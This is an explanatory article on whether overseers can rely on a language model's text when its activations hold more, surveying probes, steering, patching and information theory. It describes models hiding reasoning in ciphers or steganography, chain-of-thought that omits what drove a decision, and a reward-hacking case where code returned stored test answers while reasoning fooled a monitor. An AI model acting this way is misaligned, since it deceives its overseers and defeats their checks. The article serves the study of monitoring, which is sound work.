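# Can oversight rely on a model's outputs when its internal states hold more than the outputs show?

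## Outputs, internal states and the two ways of monitoring a model

A large language model writes its text one small piece at a time, and before each piece it computes many numbers that don't appear in the text. The simplest way to oversee such a model is to read what it writes. Another is to examine the numbers. An overseer would usually draw similar conclusions from both, but the conclusions can differ.

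In *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, Fang and Marks (2025) deliberately made a model's outputs differ from its internal states. They fine-tuned an open-weight reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, to reason in ROT-13, a cipher that moves each letter thirteen places along the alphabet, and then answer in ordinary English. One question asked for the capital of the state where the US president of 1905 was born. The model's reasoning was a long paragraph in ROT-13, where "Roosevelt" becomes "Ebbfriryg" and "Albany" becomes "Nyonal". Without using this text, Fang and Marks converted the numbers from one of the model's later layers directly into words. The result was noisy but included, in roughly the right order, "president", "Roosevelt", "born", "New York", "capital" and "Albany". ROT-13 was a convenient choice because anyone can decode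 it by hand, so the researchers could check their readings against the true text.

An overseer who could not read the cipher would have learned nothing from that paragraph about how the model got to Albany. Whether oversight can rely on a model's outputs when its internal states hold more than the outputs show depends partly on what the oversight is for. The purposes of UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, include auditing models before deployment, monitoring them during use and investigating incidents afterwards. An investigator with a full log and a few weeks has time to break a cipher, but a monitor that has to block or allow an action within a second probably doesn't.

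### From text to vectors and back

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, according to *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026). Each token has its own vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, and this vector is the starting point of the residual stream at that position. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) describes the residual stream as a shared memory that every layer reads from and writes to.

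Each layer makes two additions to it. The attention part brings in information from other positions in the text, and the feed-forward part does further processing on whatever is now at this one. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the update as a plain sum:

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + attention_ℓ + feedforward_ℓ

Here h_ℓ is the vector after layer ℓ. These vectors, one for each layer and position, are the model's activations, or its internal state. Each layer adds to the stream, so an early layer's contribution stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it. Attention at each position can use information only from that position and earlier ones.

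After the last layer, L, the model has to get from a vector to a word. It rescales the vector and multiplies it by a fixed table of numbers, the unembedding matrix W_U, which yields one score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the results add up to 1:

p(next token) = softmax(W_U · norm(h_L))

If the vocabulary had three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The software running the model draws one token at random according to these probabilities, or takes the most likely one, and appends it to the text. It then runs the model again to get the next token, so an answer of a thousand tokens takes a thousand runs.

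### What never gets written

Suppose those three tokens were "Rome", "Milan" and "Naples", and the model sampled "Rome". The log now contains "Rome", but not the 24 per cent probability on "Milan" or anything else the vector represented. *The Weight of Silence* (2026), a paper on chess-playing models, describes this as a collapse at decoding. It contrasts ordinary generation with Coconut, an experimental design that skips the collapse by feeding the vector itself back in as the next input, so those steps produce no text to read.

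*A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (Zhu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compares the storage sizes of a written token and an internal state. A token carries about 15 bits, enough to pick one item out of some 33,000. A state of 2,560 numbers at 16 bits each takes up 40,960 bits, around 2,700 times as much. This comparison is generous to the state because it counts every digit of every number, whether or not the digit means anything. It still shows that the text has room for only a small fraction of the state.

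The word "discarded" is only partly accurate, though. Only the unembedding step reads the last layer's vector, so anything that vector held beyond the chosen token is lost. But attention at later positions can still read the vectors from lower layers, so a partial result from fifty tokens back can shape the current word without ever having appeared in the text.

Lincroft and colleagues note that each run of a model has only the weights and the text in its context to work from. The model's internal states are therefore not a secret store that outlives the conversation. Anyone with both the weights and a complete log can run the model over the same text and get essentially the same activations long after the event, but the log alone is not enough.

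### What a monitor reads

An output-based monitor is a person or a program, often a second language model, that judges a model by what it writes and does. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) separates three things such a monitor might look at: the model's actions, such as the commands it runs or the files it changes; its final answer; and its chain of thought, the reasoning text that many current models write before they answer or act. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Redwood Research and elsewhere, argues for reading chains of thought for signs of intent to misbehave, but accepts that some misbehaviour will go undetected.

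The chain of thought is one of the model's outputs, although OpenAI calls it "internal reasoning" and it does look internal next to a polished answer. It is text that the model samples one token at a time, just as it samples the answer, so the same limit applies to how much of the model's internal state it can convey.

An internal monitor reads a model's activations and need not look at the text. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the work behind monitors of this kind that Google DeepMind has put into user-facing versions of Gemini. As the model processes a prompt, a small classifier takes the activations from a middle layer and flags requests for help with cyberattacks. The method is attractive partly because of its low cost, since Gemini computes the activations anyway, whereas having a comparably capable second model read every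 conversation could double the bill. These monitors are meant to catch harmful requests from users, but monitoring the model's own behaviour would work the same way.

### Tools for reading and changing activations

The classifier in the Gemini work is a probe: a small model that reads one property from another model's activations. The simplest sort, a linear probe, multiplies each number in the state h by a weight, adds up the products along with a constant b, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

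score = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If the state were only two numbers, h = (1.5, 0.5), with weights w = (2, −1) and b = −1, the total would be 1.5 and the score about 0.82. To find good weights, a researcher runs the model on labelled examples, such as cheerful and gloomy sentences, saves the activations, and adjusts w and b until the scores match the labels. This training changes only the probe's parameters and leaves the language model frozen, as in *Telling FIBS* (2026), which uses probes to look for sabotage and deception.

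A probe that does well on new examples shows that the property is decodable, meaning that it can be extracted from the model's internal state. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) state in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* that probing accuracy cannot show whether the model uses the property. They also warn that a flexible enough probe may learn the task itself instead of finding an answer already present in the activations. One check is to train the same probe on random labels and see how well it does.

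AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the usual measure of how well a probe, or any other monitor that outputs scores, performs. It is the chance that the monitor scores a randomly chosen bad case higher than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing gives 0.5, which *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) uses as the baseline for its probes, and perfect ranking gives 1. If three bad cases score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 and three good ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, the bad case scores higher in seven of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.78.

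The measure does not depend on the alarm threshold, which makes it useful for comparing monitors but means it can mislead when judging whether to deploy one. For example, a monitor might catch 90 per cent of bad cases and wrongly flag 5 per cent of good ones. On a million conversations of which a hundred are bad, it would raise 90 correct alarms and about 50,000 false ones. Kramár and colleagues, who had to account for real traffic, penalised false alarms most heavily when choosing their thresholds.

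The logit lens needs no training. It applies the model's own final step to an earlier layer:

lens_ℓ = softmax(W_U · norm(h_ℓ))

The result is a ranked list of the tokens that the layer points to. Fang and Marks got their English words this way. In Lincroft and colleagues' Eiffel Tower demonstration, "France" ranks first and "Paris" third for the layer-20 state at the token "Tower". The readings are rough. A token that ranks first at layer 10 may be gone by the final layer, and information that the model relies on may never rank near the top. Ferrando and colleagues report that the lens returns nothing sensible in some models, and researchers have responded by training a translation step that is applied before the lens. The more recent Jacobian lens also corrects for changes in how the layers represent information.

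Both of these tools only observe. To find out whether a model uses some piece of information, a researcher has to alter it and see whether the behaviour changes. Steering does this by adding a vector v to the state during a run:

h → h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the push. The weights don't change, and the remaining layers process the shifted state as usual. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, made one such vector by running a model on the word "Love" and then on "Hate", and subtracting the second set of activations from the first. Without steering, the model continued "I hate you because" with an insult. With the vector added, the continuation began "you are so beautiful". The later layers therefore respond to that direction. This is somewhat weaker than showing that the model relied on it without steering, and a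 large α can push the state into regions it would never reach by itself.

Activation patching stays closer to what the model does naturally, because the replacement comes from a real run:

h_target → h_source (same layer, same position)

Lincroft and colleagues explain activation patching with two prompts. The source prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", leads to "Paris", and the target prompt, "The Colosseum is in", leads to "Rome". The researcher saves the activations from the source run, then runs the target prompt again with one activation replaced by its saved counterpart. If the model now answers "Paris", replacing that activation was enough to change the answer.

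The direction of copying determines what a patching experiment can show. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, distinguish two experiments. The first copies an activation from a run that works into a run that doesn't, and if the behaviour comes back, the activation was sufficient to restore it. The second copies from the failing run into the working one, and if the behaviour breaks, the activation was necessary. Neither result implies the other. Some models have backup components that take over when the main one fails, so a patch that changes nothing is poor evidence that the information went unused. Patching also detects only what differs between the two prompts. The Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum are both landmarks, so patching between these prompts can't locate whatever handles "this is a landmark".

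### Broken output and uninformative output

The cipher model is in one respect an easy case for an overseer, because output like "Ebbfriryg" is visibly broken. So are other kinds of gibberish and loops in which a model keeps repeating the same sentence. A reader can stop the run, throw out the answer or ask for a closer look without a theory of what the model represents. Even a crude filter for non-words and repeated lines could flag such output.

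Uninformative output gives no such warning, because it looks like normal reasoning. A model might have to choose between two suppliers, with a note in its instructions that the boss prefers the second. It picks the second and writes three sensible paragraphs about price and delivery times. Every sentence is readable and may well be true, but none mentions the note that determined the choice. Fluent text might also carry a hidden message in its choice of phrases, which Fang and Marks discuss as steganography. The chain of thought in the supplier example is obfuscated reasoning, which reads normally but hides or omits what drives the behaviour. The cipher model's is encoded reasoning, which the model uses to reach its answer but the monitor cannot read.

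Whether an output looks broken depends on who is reading it. ROT-13 is noise to a busy reviewer, but a monitoring model that has learned the cipher could read it directly. The distinction still matters for what an internal monitor has to do. An overseer who sees visibly broken text already knows that something is missing and can look for it in the activations. If the text is fluent but uninformative, nobody has a reason to investigate, so the internal monitor has to flag the problem first.

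## What information theory says about internal states and text

Because of the data-processing inequality, a model's activations normally hold more information about a task than its text does, so this difference alone doesn't show that anything has gone wrong. It is harder to work out what an overseer should conclude from it.

### The data-processing inequality

Let T be some fact about the task that an overseer might want to know, such as the correct answer. Let H be the internal state the model samples from, and Y the text that comes out. Information theory measures uncertainty in bits, and a fair coin toss has one bit of it. The mutual information I(T;Y) is the average number of bits by which reading Y reduces uncertainty about T. If the software samples Y from H alone, and everything else about Y is chance, then

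I(T;Y) ≤ I(T;H)

The proof is short. Someone who already knows H learns nothing more about T from Y, because Y adds only the randomness of the draw. So H and Y together carry exactly as much about T as H does alone. The same total also equals what the text carries plus whatever the state adds for a reader who has already seen the text:

I(T;H) = I(T;Y) + I(T;H | Y)

The last term can't be negative, which gives the inequality. This term is the surplus, the information about T that is in the state but not in the text. It is zero only if the text keeps all the state's information about T, which one word drawn from a vector of thousands of numbers will rarely do.

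Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, measured how much more information a model's internal states can hold than its outputs show. They showed vision-language models pictures of three to ten objects and asked for a one-word answer on whether a particular object was there. Using the activations of one model, Qwen3-VL-8B, a probe could estimate the number of other objects with an average error of 0.6. A probe given only the model's scores for "Yes" and "No" had an error of 1.8, hardly better than the baseline of 2. This gap doesn't suggest concealment, since the question asked for only one word and didn't ask about the other objects. Logging more than the text also narrows the gap. When a probe was given several hundred of the model's top token scores, its error fell to 0.84.

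### One bit, worked through

Suppose T is a single yes-or-no fact, equally likely either way, such as whether the model noticed that a test was broken. An overseer starts with one bit of uncertainty. If a monitor gets T wrong with probability e, whichever the true answer is, its verdict carries

1 − U(e) bits, where U(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

Suppose the text is so vague that the best possible guess from it is wrong 40 per cent of the time. The text then carries about 0.03 bits, because U(0.4) is about 0.97. A probe on the activations with a 5 per cent error rate recovers about 0.71 bits, because U(0.05) is about 0.29. The probe computes its answer from the state, so the state must hold at least that much information. The probe's accuracy is 95 per cent, compared with 60 per cent for the best guess from the text, but it recovers roughly 25 times as many bits.

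A monitor needs much more information for high accuracy than for moderate accuracy. In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) calculate that a monitor of a balanced bit needs at least 0.119 bits to be right 70 per cent of the time, 0.531 bits for 90 per cent and 0.919 bits for 99 per cent. Going from 90 to 99 per cent takes more than three times as much additional information as going from 50 to 70 per cent.

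Many weak hints can together provide strong evidence. A majority vote over 101 independent hints in a log, each right 60 per cent of the time, would be right about 98 per cent of the time. Hints within one conversation are seldom independent, since a model that leaves a broken test out of its first paragraph will probably leave it out of the tenth. But an overseer can pool thousands of conversations to detect a lasting property of the model, such as a habit of favouring one supplier.

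### What the log already contains

The inequality compares a state with the text sampled from it. A real log also contains the prompt and everything the model wrote earlier, all of which stays in the model's context. The model can therefore go back to the question at any point and work on it afresh.

This makes experiments harder to interpret. Anyone who knows the history can work out the answer "Albany" from the question about the president of 1905. If "Albany" turns up in the activations halfway through a page of gibberish, the model may have carried the answer throughout or just derived it again from the question. We can't tell which from a probe at that one position.

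In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) makes the general point that a monitor with both the weights and a full log learns nothing more from the activations, because it can recompute them. A monitor without the weights can learn more from the activations, because they also carry traces of the weights, for example of a disposition that came from fine-tuning. Most monitors lack the weights, so for them the activations do hold extra information, though only relative to what they can work out without them.

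A single activation may hold less information than the transcript. The vector at one layer and position need not keep every detail of the conversation in readable form, and later layers also draw on other positions. Denamganaï therefore notes that the model's later output can depend on information missing from that vector. The inequality holds for the whole state that produces the text, so a researcher who probes one vector from a middle layer can't assume it applies.

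In principle, however, even one vector can identify the entire input. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that for practically all settings of a standard model's weights, two different prompts never produce the same final state at the last position. They also found no matching states in billions of comparisons on six models. Their method recovers a prompt exactly by trying candidate tokens one position at a time until the activations match. It needs the states at every position, and they left open how to recover the prompt efficiently from the last state alone.

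If the model's last internal state uniquely identifies the prompt, then it contains, in the information-theoretic sense, everything that follows from the prompt, including the answers to problems the model can't solve. The presence of information in that state is therefore almost no evidence that the model can use it.

### Four questions for the evidence

A study that reports hidden information in a model's activations has to get through four questions before it supports a conclusion about oversight:

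1. Is the information present in the state?
2. Can a reader of limited power extract it?
3. Does the model use it?
4. Does it bear on behaviour that an overseer cares about?

A yes to one of these questions doesn't imply a yes to the next. It doesn't imply a yes to all the earlier ones either, since a model can use information that no available probe can extract.

### Information a limited reader can use

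Mutual information assumes a reader with unlimited computing power. Such a reader learns as much from an encrypted message as from a plain one, but in practice a reader without the key usually can't decode it. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines information relative to the prediction methods a reader has, such as all linear probes. The usable information a message carries about a target T is the difference in average prediction error, measured on a logarithmic scale, between the method that best predicts T without the message and the one that best predicts T from it. If every possible method is allowed, usable information equals ordinary mutual information.

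How much information can be recovered from a state depends on what reads it. Suppose a state consists of two numbers, each +1 or −1 at random, and the answer to T is "yes" when they match. The state determines T, so it holds one full bit about T. A linear probe recovers none of it, because neither number alone gives any information about T and a weighted sum can't detect a match. Appending the product of the two numbers to the state adds no information, but it lets the linear probe read the whole bit from the third number.

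Processing can create usable information for a reader of limited ability, so the data-processing inequality fails for such readers. This suggests that a model's internal states are not always more useful to a monitor than its outputs. Writing a conclusion in English is a form of processing, and a monitor may get more from the sentence than from the vector behind it, even though the vector holds more bits. Anwar and colleagues make a similar point about two kinds of output. A monitor of limited ability can do better with the chain of thought than with the finished code, although the code determines whether there is a problem.

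Denamganaï compared methods for detecting, from the same activations, whether a hint in the prompt had caused a model's answer to a multiple-choice question. He established whether it had by running the model again without the hint. In both models he studied, a linear probe could detect the hint's effect. Tools that translate an activation into words recovered little of this information, and the English descriptions from one type of tool never mentioned the hint.

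A monitor's failure is likewise weak evidence that the text lacked the information. Anwar and colleagues split a monitor's shortfall into two parts. One comes from misunderstanding how the model's reasoning leads to its output, as with a cipher. The other comes from misjudging an output the monitor understands well enough, for instance because a plausible excuse distracts it. They expect misjudgement to account for more of the shortfall for current models, and a better monitor could reduce it without access to activations.

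For oversight, the most relevant quantity is how much information the model's internal state adds for a reader who already has the text. *Conditional probing* (2021) introduces a method of the same name that estimates this by comparing two probes. One receives a baseline and a blank in place of the state, and the other receives the baseline and the state. When the baseline is the transcript, the second probe gets no credit for information the first can already get from the transcript.

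### Does the probe read the state or learn the task?

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised the random-label check to detect probes that learn the task themselves. They trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to predict each word's part of speech from 45 tags. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the same 45 tags at random and used that tag wherever the word appeared. These random tags have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can only memorise which tag goes with each word.

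A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real task and 71.2 on the control. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between a probe's two scores its selectivity, which was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the other. The second probe could have learned almost any labelling, so its success on the real task is much weaker evidence about ELMo.

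One weakness of the check is that a high control score can reflect the state as well as the probe. The control task requires the probe to recognise the word, and a state may make that easy or hard. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reported results that conflict with the assumption behind the check. Its new type of probe scored 74 per cent on random tags, which would have made it the least selective of those compared, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

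A control also has to test for the specific shortcut a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in a state from a chain of thought will succeed. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One of the paper's controls shuffles the labels only among states at the same position, which preserves the link between position and success but removes any other signal. All 50 probes at the main layers beat this control, by an average AUROC margin of 0.28 on a Llama model and 0.26 on a Qwen model. A probe for sabotage would need a similar control if, for example, most of the sabotage examples in its training set were about code.

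### Information the model uses

A probe can pass all of these checks and still read information that the model doesn't use. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) shows this in vision models that count objects. In the middle layers, patching the positions covering the objects changed the model's answer, although probes found little there. In the final layer, probes could read the count accurately from those positions, but patching them no longer changed the answer.

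Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Depth-Wise Emergence of Prediction-Centric Geometry in Large Language Models*, found another kind of unused information in the later layers of three language models. The direction of the state vector tracked which token the model would predict. The vector's length held information about the context, but that information did not determine the prediction. At the last layer, this is because the model rescales the vector before scoring the tokens.

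Only some claims require evidence that a model uses the information a probe reads. Google DeepMind's probes in Gemini only have to flag harmful requests, so a correlation that holds in deployment is enough, even if Gemini never uses the property they read. But the claim that a model's reasoning text conceals its real reason for acting is about what the model uses, so supporting it requires an intervention such as patching.

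### From "states hold more" to "outputs are not enough"

It is tempting to go straight from a surplus of internal information to the conclusion that output monitoring fails. The step is invalid as it stands, and one way it goes wrong is that the extra information may have nothing to do with harm. Anwar and colleagues prove a bound on how much accuracy an ideal monitor of the chain of thought can gain by also reading activations:

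gain ≤ √(2 · I(B; activations | prompt, chain of thought))

B is the behaviour the overseer wants to detect, and the information is measured in nats, each about 1.44 bits. Only information about B counts, so if B is the theft of a password, the number of objects in a picture contributes nothing. A small surplus of information about B can still matter. In the earlier example, 0.03 bits raised a monitor's accuracy from 50 to 60 per cent. The bound is loose, since the formula would have allowed a gain of 20 points in that case.

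The other failure comes when the harm has to show in the model's actions. If B depends only on the prompt and the final output, an ideal monitor that reads both can't do better by also reading the model's internal states. Anwar and colleagues describe a model rewarded in training for passing two visible tests and for satisfying a monitor of its reasoning. The task was to write a function that removes nested records from a list of values. The model's reasoning described a sensible general method, and the monitor, which saw only the reasoning, cleared it, but the code just returned stored answers for the two tests. Activations might have revealed the cheating, but so would reading the code.

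An overseer has reason to look inside a model when its output doesn't settle what the overseer wants to know. Two models might submit the same faulty patch, one by mistake and the other on purpose, and an overseer couldn't tell which was which from the patch alone. If the task takes long reasoning, the model's written reasoning may help, because a single forward pass has a limited number of layers and some of the work has to pass through text. Looking inside can also be justified when the output would come too late. A log can show that a model deleted a database, but to prevent the deletion, an overseer needs evidence before the command runs.

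## What survives when a model's activations are steered

Steering lets researchers deliberately create a mismatch between a model's text and its internal state. Because they cause the disturbance themselves, they know what they changed, whereas nobody knows exactly what went wrong inside a model that fails in ordinary use.

Some of the model's information is bound to survive steering. If a researcher adds a vector at layer 33, the vector changes the state at that layer and everything the model computes from it. The vector can't change what layers 1 to 32 compute at the prompt's tokens, because those layers run first and process only the prompt. Whatever they extracted from the question remains, however bad the text gets. Steering experiments can therefore show more about whether the later layers still use that information than about whether it exists.

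### How rising strength changes the output

Steering has hardly any effect at low strengths. At higher strengths, the text takes on the intended topic or attitude, and at still higher strengths it breaks down into nonsense or repetition. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* when they steered models towards topics unrelated to the question. The change could be abrupt, with most answers either largely on topic or completely derailed.

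Sometimes the text breaks down before the intended change appears. A forum post, *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, describes an attempt to make Google's Gemma 3 models give a wrong answer to "What type of bird is a caracara?" (the correct answer is a falcon). The steering vector was the difference between a model's activations at "owl" and at "hawk" in a sentence about the caracara. The author raised the steering strength in steps, counted the answers that contained "owl", and used five simple Python problems to measure how much steering damaged the model's other abilities.

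In the smaller models, some steering strengths made the answer wrong while the coding still mostly worked. The range of such strengths shrank as the models got larger, and the largest models became incoherent before they gave the wrong answer. The three smaller models showed the same trend on two other questions, about a capital city and a planet. The author chose false facts to imitate a use of steering that matters for safety, which is to stop a model from treating a test as a test.

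The author acknowledges that this was a quick experiment with a crude method. The author suspects that larger models store facts more redundantly, across more layers, so that one vector can't override them. A commenter suggested instead that a simple vector may push a larger model's activations outside the region they normally occupy. If the fact was stored redundantly, "falcon" was probably still represented when the text became incoherent, but if the activations had left their normal region, it may not have been. A probe for "falcon" could have helped to decide between the two explanations, but the author examined only the text.

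### Models that return to the question

McKenzie and colleagues studied a case in which the model visibly recovers. They took their steering vectors from sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into thousands of features called latents, many of which correspond to a recognisable topic. They asked 38 everyday questions, such as how to add two fractions or fold a fitted sheet. In each run they added the direction of a latent unrelated to the question to the state at every token the model generated. They set the strength so that a judge model gave a model's first attempt about 30 out of 100 on average, compared with about 90 for unsteered answers.

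In one run, researchers asked Llama-3.3-70B how to calculate a probability while steering its activations towards body positions. The model began by describing standing, sitting and lying, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability fairly well. The first attempt scored 0 and the second scored 75. The steering was still on during the second attempt, which included a stray reference to Snell's law from optics.

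The models rarely recovered from steering. Llama-3.3-70B openly restarted its answer in 7.4 per cent of 4,877 steered runs, and the new attempt scored better than the first in 3.8 per cent. The four smaller models, from the Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families, recovered in under 1 per cent of runs. No model restarted in any of 7,892 unsteered runs, so the steering caused the restarts. The judge counted only explicit restarts, so it would have missed a model that drifted quietly back to the question. The researchers also chose the steering layer in Llama-3.3-70B partly because it gave clearer results, and they acknowledge that this may have introduced bias.

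To test whether something inside the model detects the disturbance, McKenzie and colleagues looked for latents whose activity differed between questions paired with their own answers and questions paired with answers to something else. They found 26. Setting all of them to zero cut restarts from 7.4 to 5.5 per cent and successful recoveries from 3.8 to 2.8 per cent, while removing random latents with similar activity caused no drop. These latents contribute to the restarts, but most restarts happened without them. They also aren't a clean detector of off-topic text, since about half were equally or less active on it. On 20 new questions, removing the 26 latents lowered the recovery rate from 5.0 to 3.8 per cent, but each condition had only about 240 runs, so this is a drop from roughly twelve recoveries to nine.

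A control experiment showed that a model can restart its answer without an internal detector. The researchers took the first 500 to 2,000 characters of steered, off-topic answers and gave them to the same model without steering, as if it had just written them (prefilling). The unsteered model restarted in 7 to 13.5 per cent of cases, compared with 2 to 3 per cent for steered runs on the same questions. About 95 per cent of its corrections improved the answer, compared with about half under steering.

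The off-topic text was thus enough to trigger the correction, and steering, if anything, made it less likely. An unsteered model that reads the same words writes "Wait, I made a mistake!" more often than the steered model does, so the phrase need not be a report of a disturbance in the model's own activations. A monitor that reads only outputs would have had the same evidence, because a paragraph on body positions is clearly the wrong answer to a question about probability.

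Having relevant text to build on accounts for just under half of the improvement in relevance after the restart. For 447 recoveries, McKenzie and colleagues compared three kinds of continuation under the same steering. Continuations scored 8.7 on a separate relevance scale with no opening text to build on, and 30.4 with a relevant opening written by the unsteered model. The text the model actually wrote after its own restart scored 54.5.

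The rest could come from internal resistance to the vector, or from the model's own correction being a better guide than a generic opening. Selection may also have contributed, because the study counts a run as a recovery only if the second attempt was better than the first. The model's own text therefore comes from runs that had already gone well, while the other continuations were not filtered this way.

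Prompting and fine-tuning also raised the restart rate, without directly changing the activations. Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 31.7 per cent of runs when the prompt told it to stop and get back on track after going off topic. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on examples of self-correction also made it restart more often, but its corrections were no more likely to succeed. How often a model restarts is therefore a poor measure of how well it can recover.

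### The same answer from a different internal state

Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, tested whether steering that produces the intended answer also puts the model in the internal state that normally leads to that answer. They began with a puzzle in which they could work out what any change to the puzzle's state should do. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to follow a series of moves and write down the puzzle's current state after each one. A state consists of one of four regions and one of two phases. The region depends only on which moves have occurred, but the phase also depends on their order, so the model has to keep track of it.

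The researchers gave the model a correct record up to some point, then edited its activations at the token for the current phase without changing the token itself. For instance, the record might show phase 1 while the edited activations represented phase 0. When the model wrote the next phase, it continued from the edited phase 80 per cent of the time under one set of rules and 91 per cent under another. Random edits of the same kind had this effect about 2 per cent of the time.

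When the researchers changed the next move, the model changed its answer accordingly, because it was applying the move to the edited value. If the edit had simply pushed the model towards a particular answer, changing the move would have made no difference. Shih and colleagues call a value a register when later computation reads and updates it in this way.

The register edit is a clear case of a model printing one value and computing from another. An overseer could not have detected this from the printed token. They could have detected it on the next line, where the model used the changed value, because applying the move to the printed phase gives a different result from the model's.

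Shih and colleagues then studied an ordinary steering method, the function vector. To build an English-to-Spanish vector, they ran a model on prompts containing ten correctly translated words and averaged the outputs of the attention components that mattered most. They tested the vector on prompts with the same translations shuffled among the words, so the examples no longer demonstrated the task.

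For comparison, they copied the final token's state from the matching correct prompt into the shuffled run, at the chosen layer and every later layer. The model then preferred the right answer on all 64 test prompts. The table shows how much of this gain the other interventions produced, measured by the change in the log-probability of the right answer relative to an alternative.

| Intervention at the final token | Qwen, present to past tense | Llama, English to Spanish |
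|---|---|---|
| Copy the natural state at the chosen layer and all later layers | 100% | 100% |
| Copy the natural state at the chosen layer only | 1.4% | −1.5% |
| Add the steering vector at its usual strength | 54% | 82% |
| Add the steering vector at the size of the natural change | 0.7% | 1.7% |

The natural change is the difference between the states that the correct and shuffled prompts produce at the chosen layer. At its usual strength, the steering vector was 77 times the size of the median natural change in Qwen and 26 times in Llama. Steering at the natural size and copying the natural state at one layer both had almost no effect. Steering therefore produced the right answer without recreating the state that the correct prompts produce at that layer.

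In Qwen, a reader couldn't even tell from the answer which vector the researchers had added, because three other vectors of the same length, including one built for another task, produced 61 to 67 per cent of the gain, more than the intended vector did. Llama responded only to the intended vector. The puzzle showed a similar mismatch. A function vector produced the target phase on 64 per cent of new examples, not far below the register edit's 80 per cent, but at most 13 per cent of its squared length lay in the part of the state that held the register.

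Steered output is therefore weak evidence about internal state, even when it is fluent and correct. It is hard to tell how weak from this study, which covers one task and one layer in each model. Shih and colleagues chose those settings because steering worked well there. The single-layer copy also replaced only the final token's state. The model may hold the task at other positions or build it up over several layers, so the natural state may still matter even though that copy failed.

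### Errors that a probe detects and steering doesn't correct

If a probe can tell from a model's internal state that an answer is wrong, steering that state might correct the answer. Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, tested this with Llama-3.1-8B on medical exam questions. The study focuses on wrong answers to questions the model usually gets right, meaning that at least six of ten sampled answers were correct. These errors look like good candidates for correction because the model evidently has the knowledge to answer the questions.

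A probe distinguished these errors from other errors with 71.6 per cent accuracy, but always guessing the more common kind would have scored 66.7 per cent. The probe caught only 34 per cent of the errors it was meant to detect. The abstract calls the 71.6 per cent "balanced accuracy", a measure that gives both kinds of error equal weight, but the balanced figure in the detailed results is 62.3 per cent.

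None of 29 steering set-ups reliably improved accuracy on 1,273 test questions. When Liu re-ran three of the conditions and recorded the full text, steering had changed between 38 and 56 per cent of the answers, but it made at least as many correct answers wrong as wrong answers correct. Steering along the direction that all the error types shared lowered accuracy by 12.1 percentage points.

Liu attributes this to heavy overlap between the direction marking these errors and directions the model needs for reasoning. A probe can pick out a signal mixed with others, but adding a vector along that direction disturbs everything that shares it. One result supports this. A small neural network that could adapt its edit to each state raised accuracy by 2.8 points, correcting 140 answers but making 104 correct ones wrong. The signals may therefore be only partly mixed, though the gain is small.

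The probe read the model's state at the last token of a finished response. A probe at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, scored only 54.4 per cent, where chance was 50. Most of the signal therefore arose during the writing, and some of it may reflect the written text. These results do not show that the model knew its answers were mistaken and gave them anyway.

Outputs were more useful here than activations when an overseer could sample enough of them. Taking the majority answer from ten samples raised test accuracy by 7.4 points. Agreement among the ten samples also predicted whether an answer was correct better than a probe on the activations did (AUROC 0.80 versus 0.72). The probe needed only one response, so it took about a tenth of the compute. Liu suggests using the probe to decide when a model should decline to answer, which requires no steering.

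### Steering that leaves the text fluent

An overseer can see nonsense and off-topic answers, but steering would be harder to catch if it changed only what the reasoning mentions and not the model's behaviour. Duzan and Stickland (2026) ran a small test of this in *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*. They asked Qwen3-8B to choose the best library and write code with it, and added a remark against its usual choice, such as a colleague's preference for another library. The model switched libraries in 20 of 44 runs. A judge model that read the chain of thought detected the remark's influence in 18 of those 20.

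The researchers then steered the model with a vector built from sentences about justifying decisions on technical grounds. The model switched about as often as before, in 19 runs, but the judge found the remark's influence in the reasoning in only 12 of them (63 per cent). The remark still appeared to change the decision, while the reasoning mentioned it less.

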